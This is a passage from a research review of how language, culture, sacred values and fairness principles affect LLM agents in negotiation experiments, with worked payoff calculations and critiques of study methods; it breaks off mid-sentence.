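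Sun and Wang (2025), in *The fragility of “cultural tendencies” in LLMs*, objected that the original tests had only 4 to 12 items per task and covered two models. They tested eight models, mostly with 30 to 60 items per experiment, and found almost no overall effect of language. However, one of their experiments told the models to answer as an average Chinese person. Lu and colleagues had found that such an instruction moves English answers towards the Chinese pattern, so it may have hidden a language effect there, though this would not explain the results of the other experiments. *Understanding Cultural Alignment in Multilingual LLMs via Natural Debate Statements* (2026) also reports that switching between English and Chinese left most models' scores on most of Hofstede's dimensions without a significant change.

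*When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) separated the effect of language from that of nationality, which usually changes with it. Three models advised users on ten personal dilemmas, such as whether to accept an arranged marriage. Users stated their nationality in either the local language or English, for example "I am from India" in Hindi or in English. Two other models rated the advice from 1 (collectivist) to 5 (individualist). Writing in the local language moved Claude Sonnet 4.5's advice 0.14 points towards collectivism and Gemini 2.5 Flash's 0.14 points towards individualism, while GPT-5.4's advice did not change significantly. If using a language simply made models express its speakers' values, Claude and Gemini should have moved in the same direction.

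### Three games in four languages

In *The Language of Bargaining*, Sinha, Kumar and colleagues (2026) tested whether language affects bargaining itself. They paired four models (GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 Turbo, Claude 3 Haiku and Claude 3.5 Haiku, all now well out of date) in every combination of roles. Each of the 12 pairings played three games 30 times in each language (English, Hindi, Punjabi and Gujarati), for a total of 4,320 games.

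In the Ultimatum Game, the first player proposes how to divide 100 units. If the second player rejects the offer, both get nothing. The second player accepted 93.1 per cent of the time in English, 88.3 per cent in Hindi, 86.7 per cent in Punjabi and 84.4 per cent in Gujarati. The Punjabi and Gujarati rates were significantly lower than the English rate, but the Hindi rate was not. Lower offers may explain the Punjabi result, since opening offers averaged 38.0 units in Punjabi and 43.3 in English. They can't explain the Gujarati result, because opening offers in Gujarati averaged 43.2.

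Failed negotiations rose from about 2 per cent of games in English to 6 per cent in Gujarati, not from 7 to 16 per cent as the acceptance rates suggest. A deal pays out 100 units in total and a failure pays nothing, so the two players' average payoffs should add up to the percentage of games that ended in a deal. They add up to 98.3 in English and 93.9 in Gujarati. The acceptance rates are lower because they count only acceptances by the second player. In the remaining deals, the first player presumably accepted a counter-offer.

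The instructions were in English, with a line such as "You speak and bargain only in Hindi. Negotiate accordingly." The English games had no such line, so the comparison changes both the language and whether the model is told to bargain. Sinha and colleagues checked the wording by rerunning the Ultimatum Game with two paraphrases of the line and with a version in the target language. The second player's acceptance rates were as follows.

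| Wording | English | Hindi | Gujarati | Punjabi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 93.1% | 88.3% | 84.4% | 86.7% |
| First paraphrase | 93.3% | 87.5% | 78.3% | 70.0% |
| Second paraphrase | 93.3% | 89.2% | 73.3% | 75.8% |
| Target language | 91.9% | 83.7% | 75.3% | 68.9% |

The gap for Gujarati and Punjabi appeared every time and was wider than in the original, so an accident of phrasing probably didn't cause it. In the original, talks also ran longer in all three Indian languages, but that finding did not hold up. With the instruction in the target language, the English talks were the longest.

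In the Buy-Sell Game, a seller with a minimum price meets a buyer with a maximum price. Games in the Indian languages ended in agreement slightly more often than games in English, at 98.8 to 100 per cent against 97.1 per cent, and the division of the gain did not differ significantly. But these rates come from 350 English games and only 308 Punjabi ones, out of 360 planned for each language. If the missing games broke down, the Punjabi rate is too high. The choice of model mattered far more than the language. In English, GPT-4o as seller sold for 19 to 20 units above its minimum price and GPT-3.5 for less than one unit above, while switching languages changed the average by about one unit.

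The Resource Exchange Game gives each agent a stock of two goods to trade, for example 25 of one and 5 of the other. The average number of units traded rose from 16.1 in English to between 18.6 and 18.8 in the Indian languages. Sinha and colleagues describe this as richer exploration in a cooperative setting. That description seems too generous. A player's payoff is the total number of units it ends up with, so trading can't change the combined payoff, which is 60 in every language.

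### Haggling in English and Korean

Eom and Khandwekar (2026), *Cross-Lingual Persona Effects in LLM Negotiation*, found a much larger difference using a recent model, Gemini 3.6 Flash, as both buyer and seller. The agents negotiated over 12 items from Craigslist, such as phones, cars and flats. Each agent had a private target price, and the seller opened at the listing price. They alternated for up to 16 turns, and either could end the talks by accepting or rejecting. The researchers varied the language, whether the seller urgently needed cash, and whether the buyer was cooperative, headstrong or neutral (no assigned persona). Running each combination three times gave 432 attempted negotiations, of which 430 were usable.

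The agents agreed in 52.5 per cent of the English negotiations and 77.3 per cent of the Korean ones. Cooperative buyers nearly always reached a deal in both languages. For headstrong buyers, the agreement rate rose from 34.0 per cent in English to 59.7 per cent in Korean, and for neutral buyers, from 25.0 to 73.6 per cent.

Eom and Khandwekar measured every price *p* on a common scale:

*z* = (*p* − buyer's target) / (seller's target − buyer's target)

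The buyer's target is 0 on this scale and the seller's is 1. If the targets are $60 and $100, each 0.1 is worth $4, and the buyers' first offers differed between the languages by only about $1. Over the rest of the negotiation, sellers negotiating in Korean came down about $14 further than those negotiating in English, while buyers came up about $3 less. The gap between buyer and seller at the end was therefore about $11 smaller in Korean. Most of the difference between the languages arose after the buyers' first offers, mainly because the sellers conceded more in Korean.

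Agreed prices averaged about $81 in English and $71 in Korean on the same example. This is weaker evidence, because only negotiations that ended in a deal have an agreed price, and the agents reached deals in different cases in the two languages.

A higher rate of agreement doesn't necessarily mean better bargaining. Without a persona or urgency, 32 of the 36 English negotiations ended with someone walking away. The buyer walked away in 28 of these, typically within eight turns and after treating its target as a hard limit. The seller's target was above the buyer's, so if both targets were limits, walking away was correct. The agents negotiating in Korean seem to have treated targets more loosely. An agent that drops to $71 to get a deal would serve a seller badly if the seller meant $100 as a minimum.

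The researchers repeated the whole design with Qwen3.7 Flash. Agreement was again higher in Korean, at 48.6 against 34.7 per cent, and sellers again conceded more. However, the uncertainty interval for the 13.9-point difference extended to zero, and the difference was more even across the three kinds of buyer. The effect may have the same direction in other models, but its size evidently varies between them.

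### Politeness and face

Korean has a reputation for politeness, so softer wording may have kept the negotiations going. Eom and Khandwekar examined this possibility using a theory by the linguists Penelope Brown and Stephen Levinson, in which face is the public self-image that people want others to respect. A face-threatening act is anything that endangers it, such as a refusal or a criticism. A speaker can do this bluntly ("No, $90") or soften it. Positive politeness expresses liking or common ground, negative politeness shows reluctance to impose, and going off record means only hinting.

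Another model, Qwen3.7 Flash, labelled every turn. In both languages, 87 to 92 per cent of turns contained a face threat, as expected in haggling, where most turns reject the other side's price. Sellers softened 3.6 per cent of these threats in English and 11.7 per cent in Korean. Buyers softened 44.9 per cent in English and 51.6 per cent in Korean.

These figures do not establish that politeness caused the extra deals. The experiment varied the language, and both the wording and the concessions changed with it, so the language may have affected each separately. An agent that is about to lower its price may also phrase its message more gently, in which case the concession explains the politeness. The researchers also only spot-checked the labels informally. Korean verb endings mark the level of politeness, so the judge may have counted ordinary grammar as softening.

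The pattern of concessions doesn't fit the politeness explanation very well either. Polite wording should mainly affect the agent that receives it. But in Korean, sellers softened their wording three times as much, and the buyers who received it conceded less. The sellers conceded more, although the buyers' wording had changed fairly little. Politeness might still have kept some buyers from walking away. An experimenter could test this by fixing the sequence of offers, rewriting only the wording around them, and seeing whether the other agent responds differently.

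### The language a model reasons in

An agent can write in one language and reason in another. In *The Price of Thought*, Hakimov, Bernard and colleagues (2026) had models play three cooperative and bargaining games against copies of themselves in English, German and Italian. In Deal or No Deal, two agents divide items that each values differently. In another game, they arrange objects on separate grids until the grids match, and in the third, they choose what to keep aboard a sinking balloon.

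The open-weight models wrote their messages in the language of the game but reasoned almost entirely in English. Only 6 per cent of their reasoning messages were in German in the German games, and 3 per cent were in Italian in the Italian games. For Claude 4, the only commercial model whose reasoning the researchers could inspect, 84 per cent of reasoning messages were in the language of the game in both cases.

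A model that plans in English can still score differently depending on the language of the negotiation. GPT-OSS, an open-weight model, scored 50.0 out of 100 in the English version of Deal or No Deal, 34.9 in German and 29.0 in Italian. Hakimov and colleagues used only 40 cases of this game per language. The score also penalises formatting errors, so these differences might reflect failures to follow the rules as much as different bargaining. Whether a model reasoned usually affected its score more than the language did. Across the three games, GPT-5 averaged between 88 and 95 with reasoning and between 57 and 64 without it.

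A useful experiment would be to have the model plan in English but write in Korean. If the Korean sellers' concessions disappeared, they probably came from planning in Korean. If they remained, they more likely came from reading or writing it.

### Does the language effect come from culture?

Neither study can separate culture from the other possible causes. The Korean result is easy to explain by culture, since East Asia is the usual example of a face culture and agents that avoid open conflict should reach more deals. But someone could also have explained the opposite result by culture.

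Translation may have weakened the instruction to "headstrong" buyers in Korean, as Eom and Khandwekar acknowledge. But this can't be the whole explanation, since the gap between languages was widest for neutral buyers, who had no persona text to translate. Even when the seller had no urgency, neutral buyers reached agreement in 11 per cent of English negotiations and 50 per cent of Korean ones. Their prompt contained only the listing and a sentence giving the agent's role and prices. The Korean for "target price" may sound less binding than the English, and testing a few alternative translations would show whether it does.

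Translation can also make a text friendlier. The translating model added a friendly closing line, such as an invitation to message the seller, to 4 of the 12 item descriptions, and the researchers removed these lines. They had one fluent speaker check the text, which would catch an added sentence more reliably than a slight change of tone.

Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026) had a worse translation problem in *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*. Five models played a repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by betraying the other but both lose if both betray. The payoffs were penalties in all five languages, but the Arabic and Chinese prompts told the agents to maximise a reward. The researchers therefore decline to attribute the differences to language or culture. The most cooperative language also varied from model to model, which is hard to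 explain if each language carries its own culture. Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues (2025) found similar inconsistency in *Strategic Communication and Language Bias in Multi-Agent LLM Coordination*, where they let agents talk before choosing in this game. Talking generally made Llama 4 Maverick more cooperative in English and Arabic and less so in Vietnamese, while GPT-4o became slightly less cooperative in all three.

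Weak competence in the language is a plausible explanation for the Indian results. Models have presumably been trained on much less Gujarati and Punjabi than Hindi, and acceptance rates fell furthest in those two languages. Weak competence is less likely to explain the Korean results, since Gemini 3.6 Flash is a recent model and the negotiations were simple.

The settings also stayed American. The Korean-speaking agents haggled over items in US cities at dollar prices, so the experiment cannot show how an agent would behave in a Korean market, let alone how Koreans would. Eom and Khandwekar compared two kinds of same-language pair and did not pair a Korean-speaking agent with an English-speaking one, so their result leaves open whether a language difference between negotiators causes conflict.

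### What a mixed-language test would have to vary

The obvious next step, which Eom and Khandwekar propose, is to pair a Korean buyer with an English seller and the reverse. Let *A* be the agreement rate, with the buyer's language first. The effect of the mismatch itself is

½(*A*(Korean, English) + *A*(English, Korean)) − ½(*A*(Korean, Korean) + *A*(English, English))

With Gemini, Korean pairs agreed 77.3 per cent of the time and English pairs 52.5 per cent, an average of 64.9 per cent. Mixed pairs that agreed about 65 per cent of the time would therefore show no sign of a clash, even though they did worse than Korean pairs. Comparing the two kinds of mixed pair would also show how much the buyer's and the seller's language each matter. If the Korean seller is responsible for the extra deals, English buyers with Korean sellers should agree about 77 per cent of the time, and Korean buyers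 with English sellers about 52 per cent.

Experiments have to vary the language of the instructions separately from the language of the messages, because the Korean study changed both together. The English agents also need an explicit instruction to bargain in English, which Sinha's baseline lacked.

A mixed pair must either read each other's messages directly or use a translator, which can introduce its own problems. In the nearest existing experiment, *How Far Can Machine Translation Quality Take You?* (Mohammed, Naszadi and Niculae, 2026), seven agents played a version of the board game Diplomacy that rewards disarmament. Four wrote in English and three in German, French or Arabic, with machine translation between the groups. Average welfare hardly changed, but failed orders and clashes between units tended to increase with French and Arabic. They decreased with German, possibly because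 the translations into English were more formal than the originals. The translators also sometimes turned "disarmament" into "armament", and games with more of these errors had more clashes. An observer who saw only the outcomes could easily attribute such clashes to cultural differences.

Requiring agents to communicate in English can itself impair their performance. *Translating the Translator* (Agrawal and Feng, 2026) found that making two cooperating agents communicate in English cut their accuracy on a question-answering task by 13.0 percentage points for Spanish and 30.6 for Hindi. The model was small and old, so the loss is probably much lower today. Researchers could measure the current loss by having two agents that share a language negotiate while their messages are translated into the other language and back.

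Comparing languages would not identify a value effect unless the experimenter also varied the agents' values. Agents in each language could receive explicit priorities, such as relationship first or contract first, and the experimenter would have to check how faithfully they acted on those priorities in both languages. If using Korean changes the outcome by making an agent care more about the relationship, giving both sides the same explicit priorities should shrink the gap between the languages. The negotiation would also need to cover several issues, because if price were the only one, a seller who values harmony and a seller who bargains badly would both lower the price. In the late-delivery case, a supplier's agent that cared more about the relationship in Korean should give up money in exchange for a future order, while one that merely bargained worse in Korean would get nothing in return.

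## When different priorities help a deal and when they block it

Two sides negotiating over several issues have more to trade when their priorities differ. If a seller cares mainly about reputation and a buyer mainly about money, each can give up what matters less to them, whereas two sides that both care mainly about money have to compete for it. So a mixed pair, in which the agents' value priorities come from different cultures, is not at a disadvantage for that reason alone. If mixed pairs reach worse agreements than same-culture pairs, the cause is probably something else, such as one side refusing to compromise on a rule or not knowing what the other side wants.

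### Trading one issue for another

Additive utility, the weighted sum of what a negotiator wins on each issue, is the usual way to score such a negotiation. With a weight *w* for each issue and a level *ℓ* from 0 (lost completely) to 1 (won completely), the score is:

*U* = *w*₁*ℓ*₁ + *w*₂*ℓ*₂ + *w*₃*ℓ*₃ + …

Suppose a buyer claims that an online seller sent the wrong item. The buyer wants to get a refund, leave a bad review and receive an apology. The seller wants to keep the money, have the review removed and avoid apologising. Each side divides 100 points among the three issues, and whatever one side wins on an issue, the other loses.

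| | Different priorities | Similar priorities |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer's weights (refund, review, apology) | 70, 10, 20 | 20, 10, 70 |
| Seller's weights (refund, review, apology) | 10, 70, 20 | 10, 20, 70 |
| Potential joint gain | 0.67 | 0.02 |
| Best joint gain | 160 points | 110 points |
| Joint gain if they split every issue evenly | 100 points | 100 points |

When the priorities differ, the buyer can take the refund (70 points) and the seller can have the review removed (70 points). The apology is worth another 20 to whoever gets their way on it, for a combined score of 160. When the priorities are similar, both sides care most about the apology and only one can win it, so their highest combined score is 20 + 20 + 70 = 110. Trading therefore adds 60 points to an even split when priorities differ, but only 10 when they are similar.

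The potential joint gain in the table is a measure that Hale and colleagues use in their KODIS collection of disputes. It is one minus the cosine similarity of the two sides' weights *a* and *b*:

1 − (*a*₁*b*₁ + *a*₂*b*₂ + *a*₃*b*₃) / (√(*a*₁² + *a*₂² + *a*₃²) × √(*b*₁² + *b*₂² + *b*₃²))

The measure is 0 if the sides have identical weights and 1 if they care about entirely different issues. With different priorities, the top of the fraction is 700 + 700 + 400 = 1,800 and the bottom is 5,400, so the measure is 1 − 1,800/5,400, or 0.67. With similar priorities, it is 1 − 5,300/5,400, or 0.02.

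This measure is only a rough guide to how many points a trade can add. If each side's weights sum to 100 and the sides want opposite things on every issue, the best joint gain is 100 plus half the sum of the absolute differences between their weights. Weights of (100, 0, 0) and (50, 50, 0) allow 150 points, as do weights of (50, 50, 0) and (50, 0, 50), but the measure is 0.29 for the first pair and 0.50 for the second. It also doesn't account for issues on which the sides agree. A seller who is happy to apologise gives the buyer 20 points without losing any, whatever the weights.

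Two agents with identical weights can never score more than 100 points between them in a dispute like this. A mixed pair that scores 120 out of a possible 160 has a higher total, but it has captured only a third of the gain available from trading. A fair comparison of mixed and same-culture pairs would therefore use the share of the available gain that each pair captured. Hale and colleagues expect effective negotiators to score higher where the potential is higher, and suggest that people from different cultures may fail to realise that potential because they misunderstand each other.

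### A rule that cannot be traded

So far, each side has been willing to give up ground on any issue in return for enough on the others. But if the seller will never apologise and the buyer will reject any deal without an apology, no agreement is possible, however they weight the issues. In the case with different priorities, the apology is worth only 20 of each side's 100 points, yet the two sides lose all 160 points they could have earned between them.

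A buyer who gives the apology a heavy weight can look like one who follows a rule never to settle without it. If the apology is worth 90 of the buyer's 100 points, a deal without it is worth at most 10, and the buyer will sensibly refuse if walking away is worth 20. An experimenter can tell the two kinds of buyer apart by raising the money offered, since enough money will persuade the buyer with the heavy weight but not the one with the rule.

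Instructions to LLM agents often leave it unclear whether a priority is a preference or a strict rule. "Put the written contract first" could mean that the contract counts for more than the relationship, or that the agent must never accept less than the contract provides. The buyer's agent in the late-delivery example seems to have taken it as a rule. Two agents that both treat their priorities as rules may deadlock because of the wording of their prompts, even if people from the cultures they represent could compromise.

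### Sacred values

Psychologists call a value sacred if a community treats it as too important to compare with ordinary goods or exchange for them. *The Psychology of the Unthinkable* (Tetlock, Kristel and colleagues, 2000) found that people reacted with moral outrage to trade-offs that put a price on such values.

*Sacred bounds on rational resolution of violent political conflict* (Ginges, Atran and colleagues, 2007) tested whether the same thing happens in a real conflict. The researchers surveyed 601 Jewish Israeli settlers, 535 Palestinian refugees and 719 Palestinian students, half of whom identified with Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. All of them opposed the compromises in question. The researchers classed people as moral absolutists if they also rejected any trade over the issue, however much their people stood to gain. By this definition, 46 per cent of the settlers, 54 per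 cent of the students and around 80 per cent of the refugees were moral absolutists.

Each respondent read one of three versions of a hypothetical peace deal, assigned at random. One set for the settlers was:

- **Basic deal:** Israel gives up 99 per cent of the West Bank and takes in no refugees, and there are two states.
- **Added money:** The United States also pays Israel $1 billion a year for 100 years.
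- **Symbolic concession:** The Palestinians also give up any claim to a right of return, which is sacred to them.

Adding a material benefit to the deal reduced anger and support for violent opposition among respondents who were not absolutists, as additive utility would predict, but increased both among absolutists. Symbolic concessions reduced both among absolutists, even though they added almost nothing in practice. Israel, for example, was already taking in no refugees. Among students, a symbolic Israeli concession roughly halved the odds of intense anger and disgust. Among settlers, a symbolic Palestinian concession cut the odds of intense support for violence to a quarter. The concessions did not make respondents more confident that the deal would work, so respondents were apparently not treating them as evidence of a safer bargain.

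Ginges and colleagues also quote leaders who wanted a symbolic concession from the other side before they would bargain. In 2006 Ghazi Hamad, a Hamas leader, asked for an Israeli apology for 1948 before any talks about the right of return. Isaac Ben Israel, a former Israeli general, wanted Hamas to first recognise Israel's right to exist as a Jewish state. If the buyer in the refund dispute feels the same need for an apology, offering a bigger refund instead could make the quarrel worse.

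The respondents rated proposals rather than negotiating, and the researchers measured anger and support for violence, which are different from refusing a deal. The researchers also couldn't randomly assign people to be absolutists, so something else about absolutists may explain why they reacted differently from their neighbours. However, the researchers randomly assigned the versions of the deal, so the finding that money hardened absolutists' opposition is fairly strong.

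People who are not extremists can also have attachments like these. In *Contested Ground*, Manekin, Grossman and Mitts (2018) found that many Israeli Jews, including centrist voters, were attached to the West Bank for intangible reasons, which leaves leaders less room to bargain. It may also be quite easy to create a rule against trading. *Belief in territorial indivisibility and public preferences for dispute resolution* describes a survey experiment in Japan in which a scenario of historical ownership led some respondents to accept only an undivided territory. A sentence or two of national history in an agent's persona could presumably have the same effect.

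### Are sacred values really absolute?

Other research suggests that people trade sacred values more often than they admit. Tetlock (2003) writes in *Thinking the unthinkable* that people often accept a taboo trade-off once someone presents it as a routine choice or a tragic one.

Tenbrunsel, Wade-Benzoni and colleagues (2009), in *The Reality and Myth of Sacred Issues in Negotiations*, argue that many such issues are "pseudo-sacred", meaning that people stand on principle only when they have a good alternative to a deal. In their study, 212 business students negotiated in pairs as a logging company and a Native American tribe. The company wanted to harvest four groves of trees on land the tribe held sacred. Beforehand, some students wrote as passionately as they could about the principles at stake, while others planned their approach. The researchers also gave both sides either a 25 or a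 75 per cent chance of losing in court if they reached no deal.

When both sides had good prospects in court, 21 per cent of the pairs who had written about principles reached an impasse, against 4 per cent of the others. When both had poor prospects, the figures were 0 and 8 per cent respectively, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

This evidence is weaker than it looks. Each group had only about 25 pairs, so failure rates of 21 per cent and 4 per cent mean roughly five failed negotiations and one. The tribe's score sheet also deducted 800 points for each grove harvested, which gave the sacred trees a points value before the negotiation began. And the students were only role-playing people with a sacred value. Ginges and colleagues had studied settlers and refugees because earlier experiments relied heavily on undergraduates and unrealistic scenarios.

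The students may be the better comparison for simulations, though, because an LLM agent told that land is sacred is also playing a part, often with a score sheet in its prompt. It might hold firm when it would lose little by walking away and give way when it would lose a lot. An experimenter who tested only one of these conditions would draw the wrong conclusion about the sacred value. Studies should therefore report what each agent gets if the talks fail.

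Later polls complicate the finding about material offers. In the Palestinian Center for Policy and Survey Research and Tel Aviv University's *Palestinian-Israeli Pulse* (2024), one-sided incentives raised support for a two-state peace package to a majority among both Palestinians and Israeli Jews. Paired incentives had much less effect in a 2020 poll (Tel Aviv University, 2020). On average, about a fifth of the Palestinians who opposed a deal were prepared to change their minds, and no pair of incentives won over a majority. In a talk drawing on seven such experiments, Khalil Shikaki (2023), who worked on the 2007 study, concluded that the right conditions can reverse hardline attitudes.

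The polls and the 2007 study could both be right. Overall support can rise while absolutists become angrier, as long as enough other people are open to persuasion. *What Sustains Wars*, a later review, still warns that attempts to buy off the most committed fighters could backfire. In a negotiation between two people or two agents, no majority can outvote an absolutist.

### Guessing what the other side wants

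Even when both sides would give up any issue for enough in return, they can miss a good trade if neither learns what the other values. In the version of the refund dispute where the two sides have different priorities, a buyer who assumes that the seller cares mainly about money has no reason to offer to take down the review. Splitting every issue evenly would give each side 50 points, while trading the removal of the review for the refund and an apology would give the buyer 90 and the seller 70.

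Each side also has a reason to hide its priorities. A seller who learns that the buyer puts 70 points on the refund can demand everything else in return for granting it, which reverses the division to 70 for the buyer and 90 for the seller. Both still do better than with an even split, so some openness helps even if the other side takes advantage of it.

Language models can guess some priorities before anyone speaks. *Cooperation, Competition, and Maliciousness* (Abdelnabi, Gomaa and colleagues, 2023) simulates negotiations among six parties to a building project, including an environmental group and the project's funder. Given only descriptions of the project and the parties, GPT-4 correctly guessed the parties' preferred options 61 per cent of the time, and GPT-3.5 42 per cent. GPT-4's success rate in the negotiations fell from 81 to 60 per cent when the researchers removed an instruction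 to infer the others' preferences, though they ran each version only 20 times.

Those guesses were based on the parties' roles. That works for an environmental group, whose role largely determines what it wants, but a buyer's nationality would be a much poorer guide to what the buyer wants.

### Knowing is not the same as trading

Newer work suggests that LLM agents often know what the other side wants but fail to use that knowledge. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) had copies of Qwen3-235B, an open-weight model from 2025, negotiate ten terms of a car sale, including price, colour and warranty. How much each side valued each term was partly random. The researchers gave a ranked list of the other side's priorities to the buyer, the seller, both or neither, and ran 100 negotiations for each of these four setups. A language model then read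 the agents' private reasoning to see what they believed about each other.

By the middle of the talks, informed buyers were right about the seller's main priorities more than 70 per cent of the time. Uninformed agents also did better than chance, though this may partly reflect general knowledge, since every buyer in the experiment wanted a lower price.

Knowing the other side's priorities did not help the agents that had this information. On a scale where 0 is as bad as walking away and 1 is an agent's ideal contract, buyers averaged 0.65 and sellers 0.45 when neither knew the other's priorities. When only the seller knew, the buyer's average rose to 0.72 and the seller's fell to 0.40. When both knew, the two averages added up to 1.15, compared with 1.10 when neither did, so the information helped the pair a little.

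These averages exclude failed negotiations, which made up 13 per cent of the uninformed talks and 22 per cent of those with only the seller informed. If each failure counts as zero, informing the seller alone lowers the pair's total from 0.95 to 0.87. That drop may be partly noise, because in a second experiment the same uninformed set-up failed only 5 per cent of the time.

The sellers moved their offers towards what they thought the buyer wanted and rarely asked for something they valued in return. When a seller gave up its preferred car model or interior, the final price was on average within $1,000 of the price when the buyer conceded instead. The price depended far more on the first figure mentioned than on how much either side cared about money. Cosentino and colleagues then required both agents to write down, before each offer, what they would concede and what they wanted in exchange,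 but the agreements came no closer to the best available trades.

Other researchers have had more success by taking the estimate out of the model's hands. Konishi, Yamamoto and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Estimation via Opponent Modeling in Multi-Agent Negotiation*, gave each agent a list of hypotheses *h* about another party's weights. After every offer and statement, a program updated the probability of each hypothesis:

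*P*(*h* | offer, statement) ∝ *P*(offer | *h*) × *P*(statement | *h*) × *P*(*h*)

An offer supports a hypothesis about the other side's weights if, under those weights, it is worth about what a gradually conceding negotiator would ask for at that stage. The probability that a negotiator says an issue matters is that issue's share of the total weight. Suppose the seller in the refund dispute thinks the buyer's weights are equally likely to be (70, 10, 20) or (20, 10, 70), and the buyer says that the refund matters. That statement has a probability of 0.70 under the first hypothesis and 0.20 under the second. The probability of (70, 10, 20) therefore rises from 0.50 to 0.70 / (0.70 + 0.20) = 0.78, before the seller takes any offer into account.

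Konishi and colleagues tested this with GPT-4.1 in a six-party negotiation over a sports facility, in which only 3 of 720 possible deals suited everyone. They ran each method 500 times. The error in the table is the mean squared error of the lead party's estimates, so lower is better.

| How all the agents estimated preferences | Error | Runs in which all six agreed |
|---|---|---|
| No explicit estimate | – | 37% |
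| Direct estimate by the language model | 163 | 32% |
| Updating from offers only | 189 | 56% |
| Updating from offers and statements | 159 | 62% |

The model's direct estimates were almost as accurate as the best ones, but they led to about half as many full agreements as the best estimates did, and slightly fewer than using no estimates. Updating from offers alone gave the least accurate estimates but still did well. Konishi and colleagues suggest that their method succeeded because its errors were more even across the parties, but the errors of both methods varied a good deal from party to party. A more important reason may be that the program's estimates build steadily on earlier evidence, while a model's estimates may shift from one round to the next.

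The agents had more trouble settling on a workable deal than finding one. Without explicit estimates, an agent proposed a deal that suited enough parties in 97 per cent of runs, but the final proposal did so in only 76 per cent. In about a fifth of runs, then, the agents proposed a workable deal but ended with a worse one.

None of these experiments gave the agents cultures, and mixed-culture pairs might find it harder to guess each other's priorities. The updating method assumes that people are broadly honest about what they want. If a buyer only hints at wanting an apology because demanding one seems rude, the program would have little evidence of that priority. Hale and colleagues asked their human participants to rank the other side's priorities after each dispute, and experimenters could ask agents to do the same. If mixed-culture pairs rank each other's priorities as accurately as same-culture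 pairs but still capture less of the available gain, misunderstood priorities cannot be the reason.

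## When negotiators disagree about what is fair

Two negotiators can know exactly what each other wants, be willing to trade on every issue, and still fail to agree. Several deals may leave both of them better off than no deal, but they may apply different principles of fairness when choosing among those deals. This is called normative disagreement. Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues (2021) argue in *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* that it is a risk for AI systems that different companies train separately and then send to bargain with one another, because each company may build in its own idea of fairness.

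### Three fair answers to one game

Stastny and colleagues use a lopsided version of the game Bach or Stravinsky, also called the Battle of the Sexes. Each of two players chooses option B or option S without seeing the other's choice. If both choose B, the first player gets 4 and the second gets 1. If both choose S, each gets 2. If their choices differ, neither gets anything. Two firms would be in this position if they had to sign the same standard contract to work together, and one of the two contracts on offer favoured the first firm.

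A welfare function is a formula that scores an outcome for the players as a group, so it turns a principle of fairness into a way to choose between outcomes. The players can also toss a coin they can both see, and both choose B on heads and S on tails. On average, the first player then gets (4 + 2)/2 = 3 and the second gets (1 + 2)/2 = 1.5. Three common welfare functions score the possibilities as follows.

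| Principle | What it maximises | B | S | Coin toss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | The total | **5** | 4 | 4.5 |
| Egalitarian | The worse-off player's payoff | 1 | **2** | 1.5 |
| Nash | The product of the expected payoffs | 4 | 4 | **4.5** |

Each principle leads to a different answer. A biased coin would not improve the product, because if B comes up with probability *p*, the product is (2 + 2*p*)(2 − *p*), which is highest when *p* is ½.

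All three principles meet two conditions that most theorists accept. They never select an outcome if another would help one player without hurting the other, and they are impartial, meaning that swapping the players' names doesn't change the score. These conditions still rule out some demands. If the options paid (15, 10) and (1, 11), no principle that meets both conditions would support a second player who insisted on (1, 11) to gain one point.

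Suppose one developer trains the first player's agent to maximise the total, and another trains the second player's agent to help whoever is worse off. The first agent chooses B, the second chooses S, and both get nothing. Each agent chose the option that pays it more, so this looks like greed. But if the developers swapped principles, the first agent would choose S and the second would choose B. Both would still get nothing, though each would have chosen the option that pays it less. An experimenter can use this swap to tell principled agents from selfish ones, because selfish agents would both choose the option that pays them less only if they misjudged each other.

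### When the principles agree

Normative disagreement can arise only in an asymmetric game. In a symmetric game, if the players can reach one pair of payoffs, they can also reach the same pair swapped. Suppose option B gives payoffs of (3, 2) and option S gives (2, 3). Tossing a coin to choose between them gives each player 2.5 on average. This is the best result for the worse-off player and the highest product of the two average payoffs, and its total of 5 equals that of either option, so no impartial principle gives either player a reason to object to the coin toss.

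Players who meet repeatedly can take turns instead. *The Coordination Gap* (2026) describes earlier experiments in which people played a similar game, also with payoffs of (3, 2) and (2, 3), and some pairs alternated almost perfectly. Alternating in the asymmetric game would also give the players 3 and 1.5 on average, but there it would satisfy only the Nash principle.

Even players who agree on what is fair can fail if they have no way to coordinate. *GT-HarmBench* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) had 15 language models, mostly from 2025, play copies of themselves in high-stakes stories built on symmetric games. In the 141 stories based on the Battle of the Sexes, the copies chose the same option only 47 per cent of the time, slightly less often than if they had chosen at random. The rates ranged from 23 per cent for GPT-5 Nano to 68 per cent for Claude 4.5 Opus. The utilitarian, egalitarian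 and Nash principles recommended the same outcomes in all these stories, so disagreement about what is fair can't explain the failures. Adding a trusted mediator, who does much the same job as the coin by privately recommending an action to each side, raised the rate of socially best outcomes by 31 percentage points across all the types of game in the study.

A payment can also remove the disagreement. If the first player in the asymmetric game can pay the second 1.5 after both choose B, each ends up with 2.5. This split gives the largest total, the best result for the worse-off player and the largest product. So the game describes a real negotiation well only if the winner can't easily compensate the loser, for example because the stakes are reputations or because one side refuses to trade on the issue at any price.

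The utilitarian and egalitarian principles also assume that one player's points are comparable with the other's. Recording the second player's payoffs in a currency worth a third as much triples them. The totals become 7 for B and 8 for S, so the utilitarian principle now selects S, while the Nash principle still selects the coin toss. The same problem can arise in simulations where each side divides its own 100 points among the issues, because there is no evidence that a point is worth the same to both. Two experimenters who use different scales could disagree about which agreement is best even if they apply the same principle.

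### Experiments with learning agents

Stastny and colleagues tested their argument with reinforcement-learning agents, which learn by trial and error what actions bring rewards. These agents were not language models, could not exchange messages, and knew each other's rewards.

The agents played in four environments. Cooperation has one obvious meaning in two of them, the repeated prisoner's dilemma and the Coin Game. In the Coin Game, two players move around a grid and get 1 point for any coin they pick up, but lose 2 when the other player takes a coin of their colour. The other two environments, the repeated B and S game and a new version of the Coin Game, allow several fair outcomes. The new version has "cooperation coins", which the players can collect only together, and "disagreement coins", which a player collects alone. Collecting only cooperation coins gives the largest total but favours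 one player. A principle that also accounts for inequality would let the other player take a disagreement coin now and then.

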